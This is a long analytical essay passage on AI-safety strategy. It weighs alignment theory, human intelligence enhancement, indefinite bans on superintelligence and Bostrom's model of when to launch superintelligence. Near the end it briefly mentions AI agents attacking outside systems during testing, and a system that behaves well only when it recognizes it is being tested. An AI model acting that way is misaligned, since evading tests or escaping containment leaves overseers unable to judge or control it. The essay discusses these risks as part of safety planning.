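Some mathematicians doubt that alignment offers problems they could solve. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion of what mathematicians should do now that AI can prove major theorems, one participant called many of the problems "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and a working mathematician agreed. Theorems about arbitrary programs are hard to prove because programs vary so much. Other problems are not yet clearly defined. For instance, an agent may need to consider what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, but nobody has settled the rules for such reasoning.

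Kosoy replies that a competent civilization would at least make a serious attempt at alignment theory before trying something else. In 2023 she reported that her program had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole effort. The NP-hardness results are not such an obstacle, but they suggest that a workable theory may have to depend on very specific assumptions.

Past failures are weak evidence against alignment theory because so few people have tried. A commenter on MIRI's strategy guessed that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches, and pointed out that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades searching for the ether before special relativity made it unnecessary. The comparison is encouraging only if one good idea could also solve alignment. A more pessimistic participant in the mathematicians' discussion thought that three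 times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution.

#### It may not describe real systems

Kosoy's theorems concern idealized learners, while today's most capable systems are neural networks that nobody fully understands. Resolution explains that long-run safety guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks or any other learner that could plausibly reach superintelligence. It proposes trying to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then changing how developers train models so that the assumptions come closer to being true.

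A defender of the theory argued in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have average regret that shrinks toward zero, given some natural set of starting beliefs. The same would apply to neural networks, though nobody yet knows the right starting beliefs or how fast the regret shrinks. Without knowing both, an engineer cannot tell whether a network will learn its user's values within a month or only after it has become dangerous.

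During a complete halt, theorists would not need to explain existing models, so they could also work toward a new design that satisfies the assumptions of their theorems. In early work in this direction, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage for agents based on Kosoy's approach. The actual machine would still have to match the mathematics. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Her cautious tests are meant to catch such failures while the systems are still weak.

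#### It may come too late

In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her program would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time, since most of the work remained. The program's small size was part of the problem. When CORAL asked for money to hire a third researcher, it had two and had spent about $400,000 in a year. The request raised nothing. Kosoy says many of the problems are ready for people to work on in parallel, so more funding could help.

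MIRI's history is more discouraging. It concentrated on the theory of agents from 2013, then moved in 2017 to a more engineering-heavy program, which it said in 2020 had "largely failed". In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) made policy and communications its main focus because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it now describes that research as a fairly small part of its work. A commenter on a newsletter from MIRI (2024) wrote that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in its Agent Foundations research to keep supporting it, though the commenter still thought the research was worthwhile.

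MIRI was judging whether alignment research could finish before AI companies built superintelligence. A halt would remove that deadline, so MIRI's decision is weak evidence of what theorists could do with thirty undisturbed years. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that people at their current level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment even without a deadline.

Other funders have become more interested in theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The full $160 million is 400 times what CORAL spent that year, although the grant also pays for experiments. Gillen's team at Resolution continues work in the tradition of MIRI's theorists.

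### What AI mathematics changes

Kosoy and Pathak's paper gives an example of how AI can help. They proved most of the NP-hardness results and a regret bound of *T*^(2/3) themselves, using AI mainly to find relevant literature. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to reach a bound of √*T*, which allows about a tenth as much regret over a million rounds. The improved algorithm can drop an arm as soon as its results look wrong, whereas the first had to play each chosen arm for a fixed number of rounds.

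The people had already chosen the problem and decided what the learner should compete against. Resolution predicts that such choices will remain difficult to automate, and suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, mentions a collection of computer-checked proofs of results relevant to AI safety. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that its definition of an aligned AI captures what people want. Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems while the invitation was being prepared, and someone still has to decide which problems matter.

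Resolution believes that theory and experiments can each catch errors that the other misses, which would let people supervise more AI research at once, but it is not confident that this will work in time. Gillen is also unsure how much AI will help. A halt that left today's models in use, as MIRI's draft would, could at least give theorists decades with tools that already improve their proofs.

### The case for smarter people

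Yudkowsky does not expect a clever theory from today's researchers to solve alignment, so he advises halting AI and enhancing human intelligence first. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why they would not rely on AI to solve alignment instead. A system that could solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Developers also have no set of correct answers to train it on and no way to check whether its proposals are safe.

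Enhanced people might avoid some of this difficulty. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls humans "pre-aligned" because they share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning. MIRI adds that regulators may struggle to tell when AI research is safe enough to resume, but could more easily judge whether an attempt to enhance people had worked.

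*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) uses a "reversal test" to argue for human intelligence amplification. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and our current level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce the risk. The first premise is the weak point, because a less intelligent humanity might never build superintelligence, and smarter AI developers might build it sooner. An enforced halt removes much of this objection because it limits what developers may do with their extra intelligence.

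### Methods and timescales

Advocates usually measure the gains in standard deviations (SD), each equal to 15 IQ points. The figures below are personal estimates, and none comes from a trial that produced such gains.

| Method | Suggested gain | Time before it could help with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection and germline editing | At least 2 SD, perhaps 3 to 6 or more | Perhaps two decades of development, then 20–25 years for the children to become researchers |
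| Adult gene editing | Large, but with no reliable figure | At least 15–20 years, by one skeptic's estimate |
| Brain–computer interfaces | 3–4 SD in one optimistic suggestion; even some advocates of enhancement expect much less | Unknown |

Embryo selection means using embryos' genes to choose which one to implant. Choosing once from a few embryos gives a limited gain because siblings' genes differ only so much. In iterated selection, scientists would derive eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos and repeat the process in the laboratory. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) reports the theoretical claim that this could produce average IQs of 300 or more, over 13 SD above today's average. No living person is close to that, so the claim goes far beyond any evidence. Germline editing would instead change an embryo's genes directly.

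An advocate of these methods considers a gain of 2 SD very likely and 3 to 6 SD fairly likely, even in the first generation. The difference matters a great deal for Yudkowsky's plan, which calls for people who can do what the best current researchers cannot. A gain of 2 SD would take an otherwise average child to an IQ of 130, a level that about one person in 44 already reaches. Many such children would mainly enlarge the supply of capable researchers. A gain of 6 SD would take the same child to 190, a level that about one person in a billion would reach under a normal distribution.

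Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it is technically harder than editing embryos. An adult brain has billions of cells, and the editing tools must reach enough of them and make many changes in each. One prominent proponent now calls an earlier post on adult editing "very overly optimistic" and does not think it could work without big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery. The proponent still wants a huge project to attempt those breakthroughs, and considers germline engineering quite likely to work within a couple of decades. *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* reports that a company working on simultaneous edits has found several new ways to make editing more efficient. These would help with both embryos and adults, but they are still far from making anyone smarter.

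A reader of *AI 2040* asked why the scenario ignored brain implants that might raise intelligence by 3 or 4 standard deviations. One of its writers replied that they would have written a different scenario if they expected an effect that large. An advocate of genetic enhancement agreed that implants probably would not do much. Soares and Yudkowsky have also mentioned uploading, or running a copy of a human brain on a computer.

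### Kosoy's objections to enhancement

#### Difficulty and delay

Kosoy thinks that substantially enhancing adults is harder than solving alignment. She has a plan for alignment, and was not sure in 2023 that anyone had a serious plan for enhancing adults. One proponent of adult editing has backed away from it, which supports her view. But her comparison also depends on how promising her alignment theory is, and Yudkowsky would dispute its promise.

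She considers genetic enhancement before birth more feasible but too slow. A commenter on *New cause area*, an essay that asks funders to support human intelligence amplification, also objects that it is too slow, because a child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. The essay's author replies that bringing enhancement forward by ten years could still reduce the risk meaningfully if superintelligence is 40 to 50 years away. *FAQ*, a defense of genetic enhancement, concedes that the objection has some force if superintelligence arrives within 15 years.

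A halt is meant to delay that arrival, so its value depends on how long it lasts. A treaty with an average life of thirty years, like the one in the earlier comparison with START, has a 72% chance of lasting ten years, which the optimistic commenter on MIRI's strategy thinks could be enough for theorists to solve alignment. It has a 43% chance of lasting 25 years, long enough for an enhanced child born at the start to become a researcher. If scientists first need two decades to develop the enhancement technology, the treaty must last 45 years, and the chance of that is 22%. The enhanced researchers would then still have to solve alignment.

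#### Altered values

Kosoy compares the human brain to a huge, undocumented mess of computer code. A change that greatly increases intelligence might also alter a person's values in ways that are hard to detect, and the person might have reasons to hide the difference. In the worst case, we would hand the future to superintelligent psychopaths. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem* argues that aligning enhanced humans may be harder than aligning AI.

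Increasing human intelligence may have side effects, for a reason that *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls "Algernon's law". If intelligence helps people survive and reproduce, and evolution could have increased it but did not, then the increase probably has some disadvantage. The law has exceptions, because people could select genes more strongly than evolution did or use resources that our ancestors lacked. The disadvantage might also not matter today, such as a need for more food. But it could affect personality or mental health, which an intelligence test would not reveal.

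The risk probably depends on the method and the size of the change. Embryo selection uses gene variants that living people already carry, so researchers can check how those variants relate to personality. That evidence becomes less useful as selection moves further outside the range of existing people. Researchers have no such evidence for a new kind of brain implant. Defenders of enhancement add that societies have long experience of raising and understanding humans, which gives voters and researchers better intuitions about enhanced people than about AI.

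Genetic enhancement is also safer because it is slow. Families and teachers could observe the children for two decades before anyone relied on them, and scientists could stop after a modest gain to see how those children turned out. An enhanced adult might acquire dangerous abilities much faster. However, even enhanced people with excellent values might not want to work on alignment, and it would be wrong to force them.

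#### Legality

Kosoy believes that most countries prohibit the necessary experiments on humans, and that changing the law would be a major challenge, especially with limited time. The obstacle differs between methods. Screening embryos is legal in the United States, but many countries prohibit using edited embryos for reproduction. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, after he announced the first gene-edited babies. Regulators allow trials of gene therapies and brain implants in patients with serious illnesses, but the same risks would be harder to justify in healthy volunteers.

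This objection is weaker for a strategy that begins by halting AI. Governments that could enforce a worldwide halt for decades could probably also change their laws on medical research. Enhancement needs permission in only one capable country, whereas the halt needs nearly all of them to cooperate. The public could still strongly oppose enhancement, particularly if people suspected the benefits would go mainly to the rich.

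### Pursuing both

Kosoy suggests working on theory and enhancement in parallel, on the assumption that enhanced people would be safe. The two efforts mostly need different specialists, so neither would slow the other much. If enhanced researchers did arrive, they could also build on decades of theoretical work.

Suppose, for illustration, that during a lasting halt theory has a 30% chance of success and enhancement has an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 44%. If the halt has only a 40% chance of lasting long enough, and both efforts fail without it, the overall chance falls to about 18%. Pursuing both protects against choosing wrongly between mathematics and biology, but not against the halt ending too soon. The researcher working on simultaneous gene edits still thinks alignment is most likely to come from smart people working on it now, and pursues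 enhancement partly so that somebody has a plan if a pause happens.

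## Indefinite postponement

Supporters of indefinite postponement want to ban transformative AI without naming a date for building it or a condition under which they would accept it. Their strategy therefore does not include preparing for such AI, unlike those in which theorists and enhanced researchers would use a halt to prepare. A later government could repeal the ban, but supporters are not planning for that.

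A delay can be very long without being indefinite. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) cites the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that humanity might reflect for "a million years" before undertaking projects as irreversible as building AI. That delay would still have a purpose, because the reflection is supposed to end in a decision.

Most well-known calls for a ban are conditional. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 71,000 people, calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence at least until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. It doesn't commit to lifting the prohibition even then. But the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium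 in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, also interprets it as opposing superintelligence only under conditions similar to today's.

A conditional ban can become indefinite if nobody meets the condition. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which grew into a plan to close all its reactors. Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause in the same way. He argues that developers could not strictly prove that a new system was safe, and that the chips and algorithms accumulated during the pause would make ending it more frightening each year. In 2023 he estimated a 10–50% chance of legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by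 more than a decade and have no fixed expiration date. This estimate covers more than indefinite postponement, because it includes halts that end once some condition is met.

### Who wants never to build it

Kosoy's word "Butlerian" comes from *Dune*, in which a war against thinking machines left behind the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind." *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?* (Settecase, 2024) quotes a character who explains that people had turned their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but this let other people who had machines enslave them. An AI that perfectly obeyed its owner would not remove that danger. Frank Herbert is thought to have taken the idea from the writer Samuel Butler, who warned in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving to replace humanity and called for "war to the death" against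 them (Pessimists Archive, *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*).

The clearest advocate today is Stop AI, a nonviolent protest group. It argues that no experiment could show that an AI smarter than humans would stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) confirms that the group's goal is a permanent, binding international ban. Stop AI wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4. It also wants a new federal agency whose members must believe that controlling superintelligence is impossible, so the agency could hardly ever conclude that the ban had become unnecessary.

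The group's argument sets a standard of proof that no technology meets. Nobody can prove that a ban will hold forever either, so the group would have to show that a ban is the smaller risk. Its technical proposals are also careless. It would eventually limit the training of any neural network to 10^12 operations, which it says would leave room for some specialized tools. An H100 chip could perform that many operations in about a millisecond, and they would be just about enough to train a small network to read handwritten digits. The group seems to have confused a computer's speed with the total number of operations in a training run.

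US Senator Bernie Sanders has brought a permanent ban on superintelligence into national politics. He is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their summary gives no condition for lifting the ban, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development, but only until a new federal department has safety rules in place. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the two were still promoting the bill on December 1. It has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow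 it down''* (2026).

The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower bar than outperforming the best experts at virtually everything, so the ban would cover most of what could count as transformative AI. It might even cover Astra, a model OpenAI released on the day Sanders announced the bill. The company's president said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill bans "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, which some current models arguably have.

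Bernie Sanders's stated reasons for banning artificial superintelligence would not justify a permanent ban. He says in his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that he wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", which leaves open whether he would accept one that people could control. A Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

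Other critics reject the goal itself. Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026) objects that people are handing finance, warfare, medicine and agriculture to algorithms with "no moral capacity". Alignment would not answer this objection, because an aligned algorithm would still be making the decisions. Some signatories of the conditional Statement sound similar. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary".

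| Proposal | What it would prohibit | What would end the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | At minimum, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar, temporary pause | Developing the most advanced AI | Safety rules from a new federal department |
| Sanders and Casar, permanent ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence, broadly defined | No condition named |
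| Stop AI | General-purpose models at least as capable as GPT-4 | Nothing |

### Holding a ban for fifty years

Kosoy thinks that building an adequate AI defense system without transformative AI is probably much harder than solving alignment. A ban, for example, would have to hold for fifty years.

Barnett notes that the price of computing power has halved every two to three years since 1945. In 2023, 10^24 operations cost about $1 million, and he argues, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power, that this many operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Even if governments made chips eleven times as expensive, the price would return to its original level within about a decade if the usual trend continued. The table shows how the cost of a training run that starts at $1 million would change over fifty years.

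| Price of computing power | Algorithms stop improving | Algorithms become 10% more efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | $1,000,000 | $8,500 |
| Halves every 10 years | $31,000 | $270 |
| Halves every 2.5 years | $1 | 1 cent |

Even if governments slowed progress in hardware and algorithms to a small fraction of its usual rate, a hobbyist could eventually afford a training run that once needed a company's budget.

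However, chips get cheaper because a huge industry works on them, so dismantling the most advanced factories might keep prices high for decades, though it would also harm every other use of computers. *What could a policy banning AGI look like* asks instead how governments could ban only research aimed at machines more capable in general than humanity. Such a ban would spare other computing, but inspectors would have to judge what researchers were trying to build.

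The ban would also have to outlast at least twelve American presidential elections. In the week that Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A single president with that view could end American participation.

Other countries could leave the postponement too. Suppose ten countries are able to build transformative AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of deciding to do so. The chance that none does in fifty years is only 0.7%. To raise it to 90%, each country's yearly chance would have to fall to about 1 in 4,700. This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the decisions as independent and assumes that nobody could stop a country that tried. But it also leaves out companies and private groups, which would become able to build transformative AI as costs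 fell.

Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because a country profits by becoming one, even though governments have tried several times to eliminate them. The reward for defecting on AI could be far larger. He suggests a country that built it alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. The comparison fails if leaders believe that building AI would kill them too, since becoming a tax haven does not endanger a country. But this belief would have to last fifty years, eventually among officials who had never seen a dangerous model.

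Whether an indefinite ban is harder to achieve than alignment depends on how hard alignment is. Kosoy had a research program she believed in when she compared the two. Stop AI considers alignment unsolvable, so it sees even an unlikely ban as the better option. A ban that collapses after thirty years still does some good by delaying the danger for that long.

### Cloning and nuclear tests

Countries have renounced some technologies for decades. Many prohibit human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. They did this without a world government or mass surveillance.

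A ban on human cloning is easier to sustain than a ban on transformative AI would be. Cloning a person brings little profit and no military power, and most people find the idea repellent, so few scientists want to try. The cloning ban also does not need perfect compliance. When He Jiankui violated a similar prohibition by editing the genes of human embryos, he put a few children at risk, but the broader prohibition on editing survived. A single violation of a ban on transformative AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover.

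Nuclear testing is a closer comparison in one respect, because governments had strong military reasons to continue. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, but in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and they have kept to it for more than sixty years. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

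This success was easier to achieve than a ban on AI would be. Countries could detect atmospheric explosions from far away. They could also keep their bombs and test new ones underground, so they gave up only one way of developing the weapon. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a ban on one dangerous training method that still let developers build transformative AI by other means.

Germany gave up something more valuable when it closed its nuclear reactors. But neighbors that kept theirs did not gain the power to dominate Germany, whereas a neighbor with transformative AI might gain that power.

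### Surveillance and concentrated power

As long as dangerous AI requires thousands of chips, inspectors can monitor data centers and leave most people alone. If an ordinary computer ever becomes enough, they would have to monitor nearly everyone. Barnett concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades could plausibly require a global police state, though he says he is uncertain.

Barnett quotes a scene in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined how a government might control cheap technologies that could destroy civilization. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Computers interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. Barnett fears that the distrust and corruption created by such a system would outlast it. He points out that the political cultures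 of the former East and West Germany still differ decades after reunification.

One reply is that democracies would give up the ban before they accepted a police state to enforce it. That makes a police state less likely, but it also makes the ban less likely to last, so supporters who use this reply cannot also promise a permanent ban. They would do better to argue for strict early controls on chip production, because a few factories are much easier to watch than billions of people, and fewer chips would reduce the need for surveillance later.

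Power could become concentrated long before surveillance reached people's homes. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, responded to the Statement by warning that it would be dangerous for one body to control the technology, according to Marketing AI Institute. An agency that enforced a ban would need experts who understood the forbidden methods, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the agency was using those methods itself. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other. A world government would be better at preventing defection, but it would have no rival to inspect it.

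### The value given up

Kosoy objects that even if a ban worked perfectly, it would give up enormous value, because the best possible outcome would be a future without transformative AI. Barnett suggests that AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer and speed up cures for aging and disease.

Many supporters hope to keep many of AI's benefits through narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the Statement, wants rapid development of tools that help cure diseases. Narrow systems can do a great deal when the task is well defined. AlphaFold, for example, can do little besides predict the shapes of proteins, but it has helped biologists enormously.

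The economic gains are harder to replace. Barnett expects them because AI could substitute for human labor in general, which a tool for one task cannot do. A large enough collection of tools might, but it would itself be transformative, so it could be allowed under a ban on general-purpose systems but not under a ban on everything transformative.

Stop AI believes that human thought should always remain "at the forefront of intelligence", and it fears that people would lose their sense of purpose along with their jobs. For anyone who agrees, a ban protects something valuable. Polls show broad support for limits on AI, but not necessarily for this view. In a survey published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 77% agreed that AI must stay under human control. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans in another poll opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and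 controllable. Neither result shows that people would refuse a safe AI that could cure them. If a majority did refuse it, their decision would also deny it to sick people who wanted it.

Another reply is that later generations can repeal a ban but cannot reverse an extinction. This is a good reason for caution even if extinction is fairly unlikely, though people would still die during the ban from diseases that AI could have cured. The argument also supports a conditional halt just as well as a permanent ban, since either can be lifted later.

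A ban also leaves humanity exposed to other catastrophes that advanced AI might have prevented, such as a natural pandemic or an asteroid impact. Suppose these have a 1% chance per century of destroying civilization, and that transformative AI would remove this risk but would itself have a 10% chance of destroying civilization. Banning AI is then safer for roughly the first thousand years, after which the accumulated risk from other causes exceeds 10%. Over fifty years, that risk is about 0.5%. On these invented numbers, the risk from other causes is a weak objection to a ban of a few decades but a decisive one to a permanent ban. AI may also add to the other dangers. Bernie Sanders's Senate office warns that people could use it to develop biological weapons that kill tens of millions.

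People who expect a ban to be permanent have little reason to fund alignment research, and those who think alignment is impossible have none. If the ban then collapsed after forty years, developers might have cheaper chips and better algorithms but no better idea of how to align what they built. Anyone who supports a permanent ban but doubts it will last should therefore want the research to continue.

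## Calculating how long to wait

A permanent ban avoids the danger of transformative AI by giving up its benefits. Anyone who wants those benefits must eventually decide when the danger is low enough. Safety work during a delay may reduce the danger, but people keep dying in the meantime, and other catastrophes remain possible.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats how long to wait as a choice of launch date. He adopts a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, rather than an *impersonal* view, which would also count everyone who might live later. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

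### Now or never

Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability *p* of killing everyone immediately. If the launch succeeds, people can expect to live another *A* years. If nobody ever launches, they can expect another *B* years. Launching now raises their life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × *A* > *B*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *B*/*A*.

Bostrom sets *B* at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). For *A*, he assumes that superintelligence would cure aging and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. This gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The threshold is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

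Bostrom warned in a reply to a critic that this means only that average life expectancy would be higher if the risk were below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. At exactly 97%, the average of 42 years would come from a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying immediately.

The threshold also depends heavily on whether superintelligence would cure aging. If it extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. If it also made each of those years twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

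### Choosing a date

People can also launch later, when the risk may be lower. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same proportion every year, so that *p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Someone alive today can then expect to live for

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁ years.

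The first term covers the years before launch. The second is the chance of surviving until launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the years that follow. The total is highest at

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or at *t* = 0 if this is negative. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months.

The table gives some of the waits that Bostrom reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

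| Assumptions | Risk of 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11 years | 76 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| Each extra year of life matters less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 32 years |

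Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best wait. If only length of life matters and the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is zero when the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years when it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years when it falls by 90%. At 1%, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, while a short wait removes most of the risk at 90%.

Discounting means giving less weight to benefits the later they come. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97% to 44%, because people have more reason to protect the lives they already have. But if life after launch would be much better, discounting can favor launching sooner, because impatient people do not want to wait for it.

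The better life would be after launch, the stronger the case for launching sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is still best whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life after launch would be. For people who want to reach that life, waiting makes sense as long as safety is improving faster than their chance of living to see it is falling.

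The last row allows for the fact that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. This lengthens the waits somewhat, but the risk at launch is still very high. With all the assumptions in the table, people would launch at a risk of 18% in the first case, 21% in the second and 58% in the third.

#### Priority for the worst off

The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many cannot wait long for a safer one. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually make the best date earlier.

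An opposing view holds that about seventy years make a full life, so the young have the most to lose and giving them priority favors a longer wait. Bostrom rejects this view because people may value old age less only because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

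### Fast to capability, slow to deployment

These calculations assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that someone could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom's more detailed model separates the years before developers can build it from a deliberate pause before they deploy it. He expects rapid safety progress at the start of the pause, because researchers could study the actual system and get its help.

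In one version, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before the system exists. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before returning to 5%. The five years of preparation reduce the risk by 23%, while the first 1.3 years of the pause reduce it by 48%. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

If people could also speed up development, the best plan in this example would be to skip the five years of preparation, build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would then launch the system at a risk of about 26%.

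The result depends on the assumed burst of progress. Amodei's account of how much researchers learn from current models supports the general idea, but nobody knows whether studying a finished superintelligence for 1.3 years would halve its risk. The calculation also puts all the danger at launch. If a superintelligence could attack outside systems during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, much of the danger would come before a pause on deployment began.

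Competition makes the pause harder to carry out. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause until its lead runs out, but such leads usually last less than the 1.3 years needed. The pause would therefore probably require an agreement, and rushing to build the system might leave too little time to negotiate one.

Bostrom also considers tests that reveal how dangerous the system is. He assumes a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. People then launch sooner after a series of passes and later after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. The tests would be much less useful than he assumes if the system recognized them and behaved well only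 while being tested.

### A general rule for waiting

A simpler calculation shows what most of these results have in common. Suppose each year of waiting costs a fraction *c* of whatever a successful launch would achieve. If we ignore the value of the years before launch, launching after *t* years is worth

*V*(*t*) = e^(−*ct*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting a little longer raises *V* as long as

−*p*′(*t*)/(1 − *p*(*t*)) > *c*,

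where −*p*′(*t*) is how much the risk falls per year. So we should keep waiting while the yearly fall in risk, divided by the chance of success, is greater than the yearly cost of waiting.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years. It initially falls by 2.8 percentage points a year, which raises the 80% chance of success by 3.5% in relative terms. If each year of waiting loses 1% of the benefit because existing people die, it is worth waiting until the relative gain drops to 1% a year, which takes about 8 years. The risk is then a little under 7%.

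If we count future generations too, individual deaths during the delay are a tiny part of what is at stake, and the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else causes extinction first. If that chance is 0.01% a year, it is best to wait about 41 years, by which time the risk from AI is about 0.07%.

| Launch date | Value at a yearly cost of 1% | Value at a yearly cost of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
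| Now | 80% | 80% |
| After 8 years | 86% | 93% |
| After 20 years | 81% | 99% |
| After 41 years | 66% | 99.5% |

The values are percentages of what a perfectly safe launch today would achieve. For someone who counts only existing people, waiting 41 years is worse than launching now. Waiting forever is not justified under either assumed loss from delay, because the risk eventually becomes so small that waiting longer loses more than it gains.

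The 1% figure is close to the actual death rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom's model uses 2.5% because that gives an average remaining life of 40 years if the death rate never changes. But most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so his model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. In his example with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, using 1% instead lengthens the best wait from eight months to 8.6 years. His case for very short waits is therefore weaker than his tables suggest, even on a person-affecting view.

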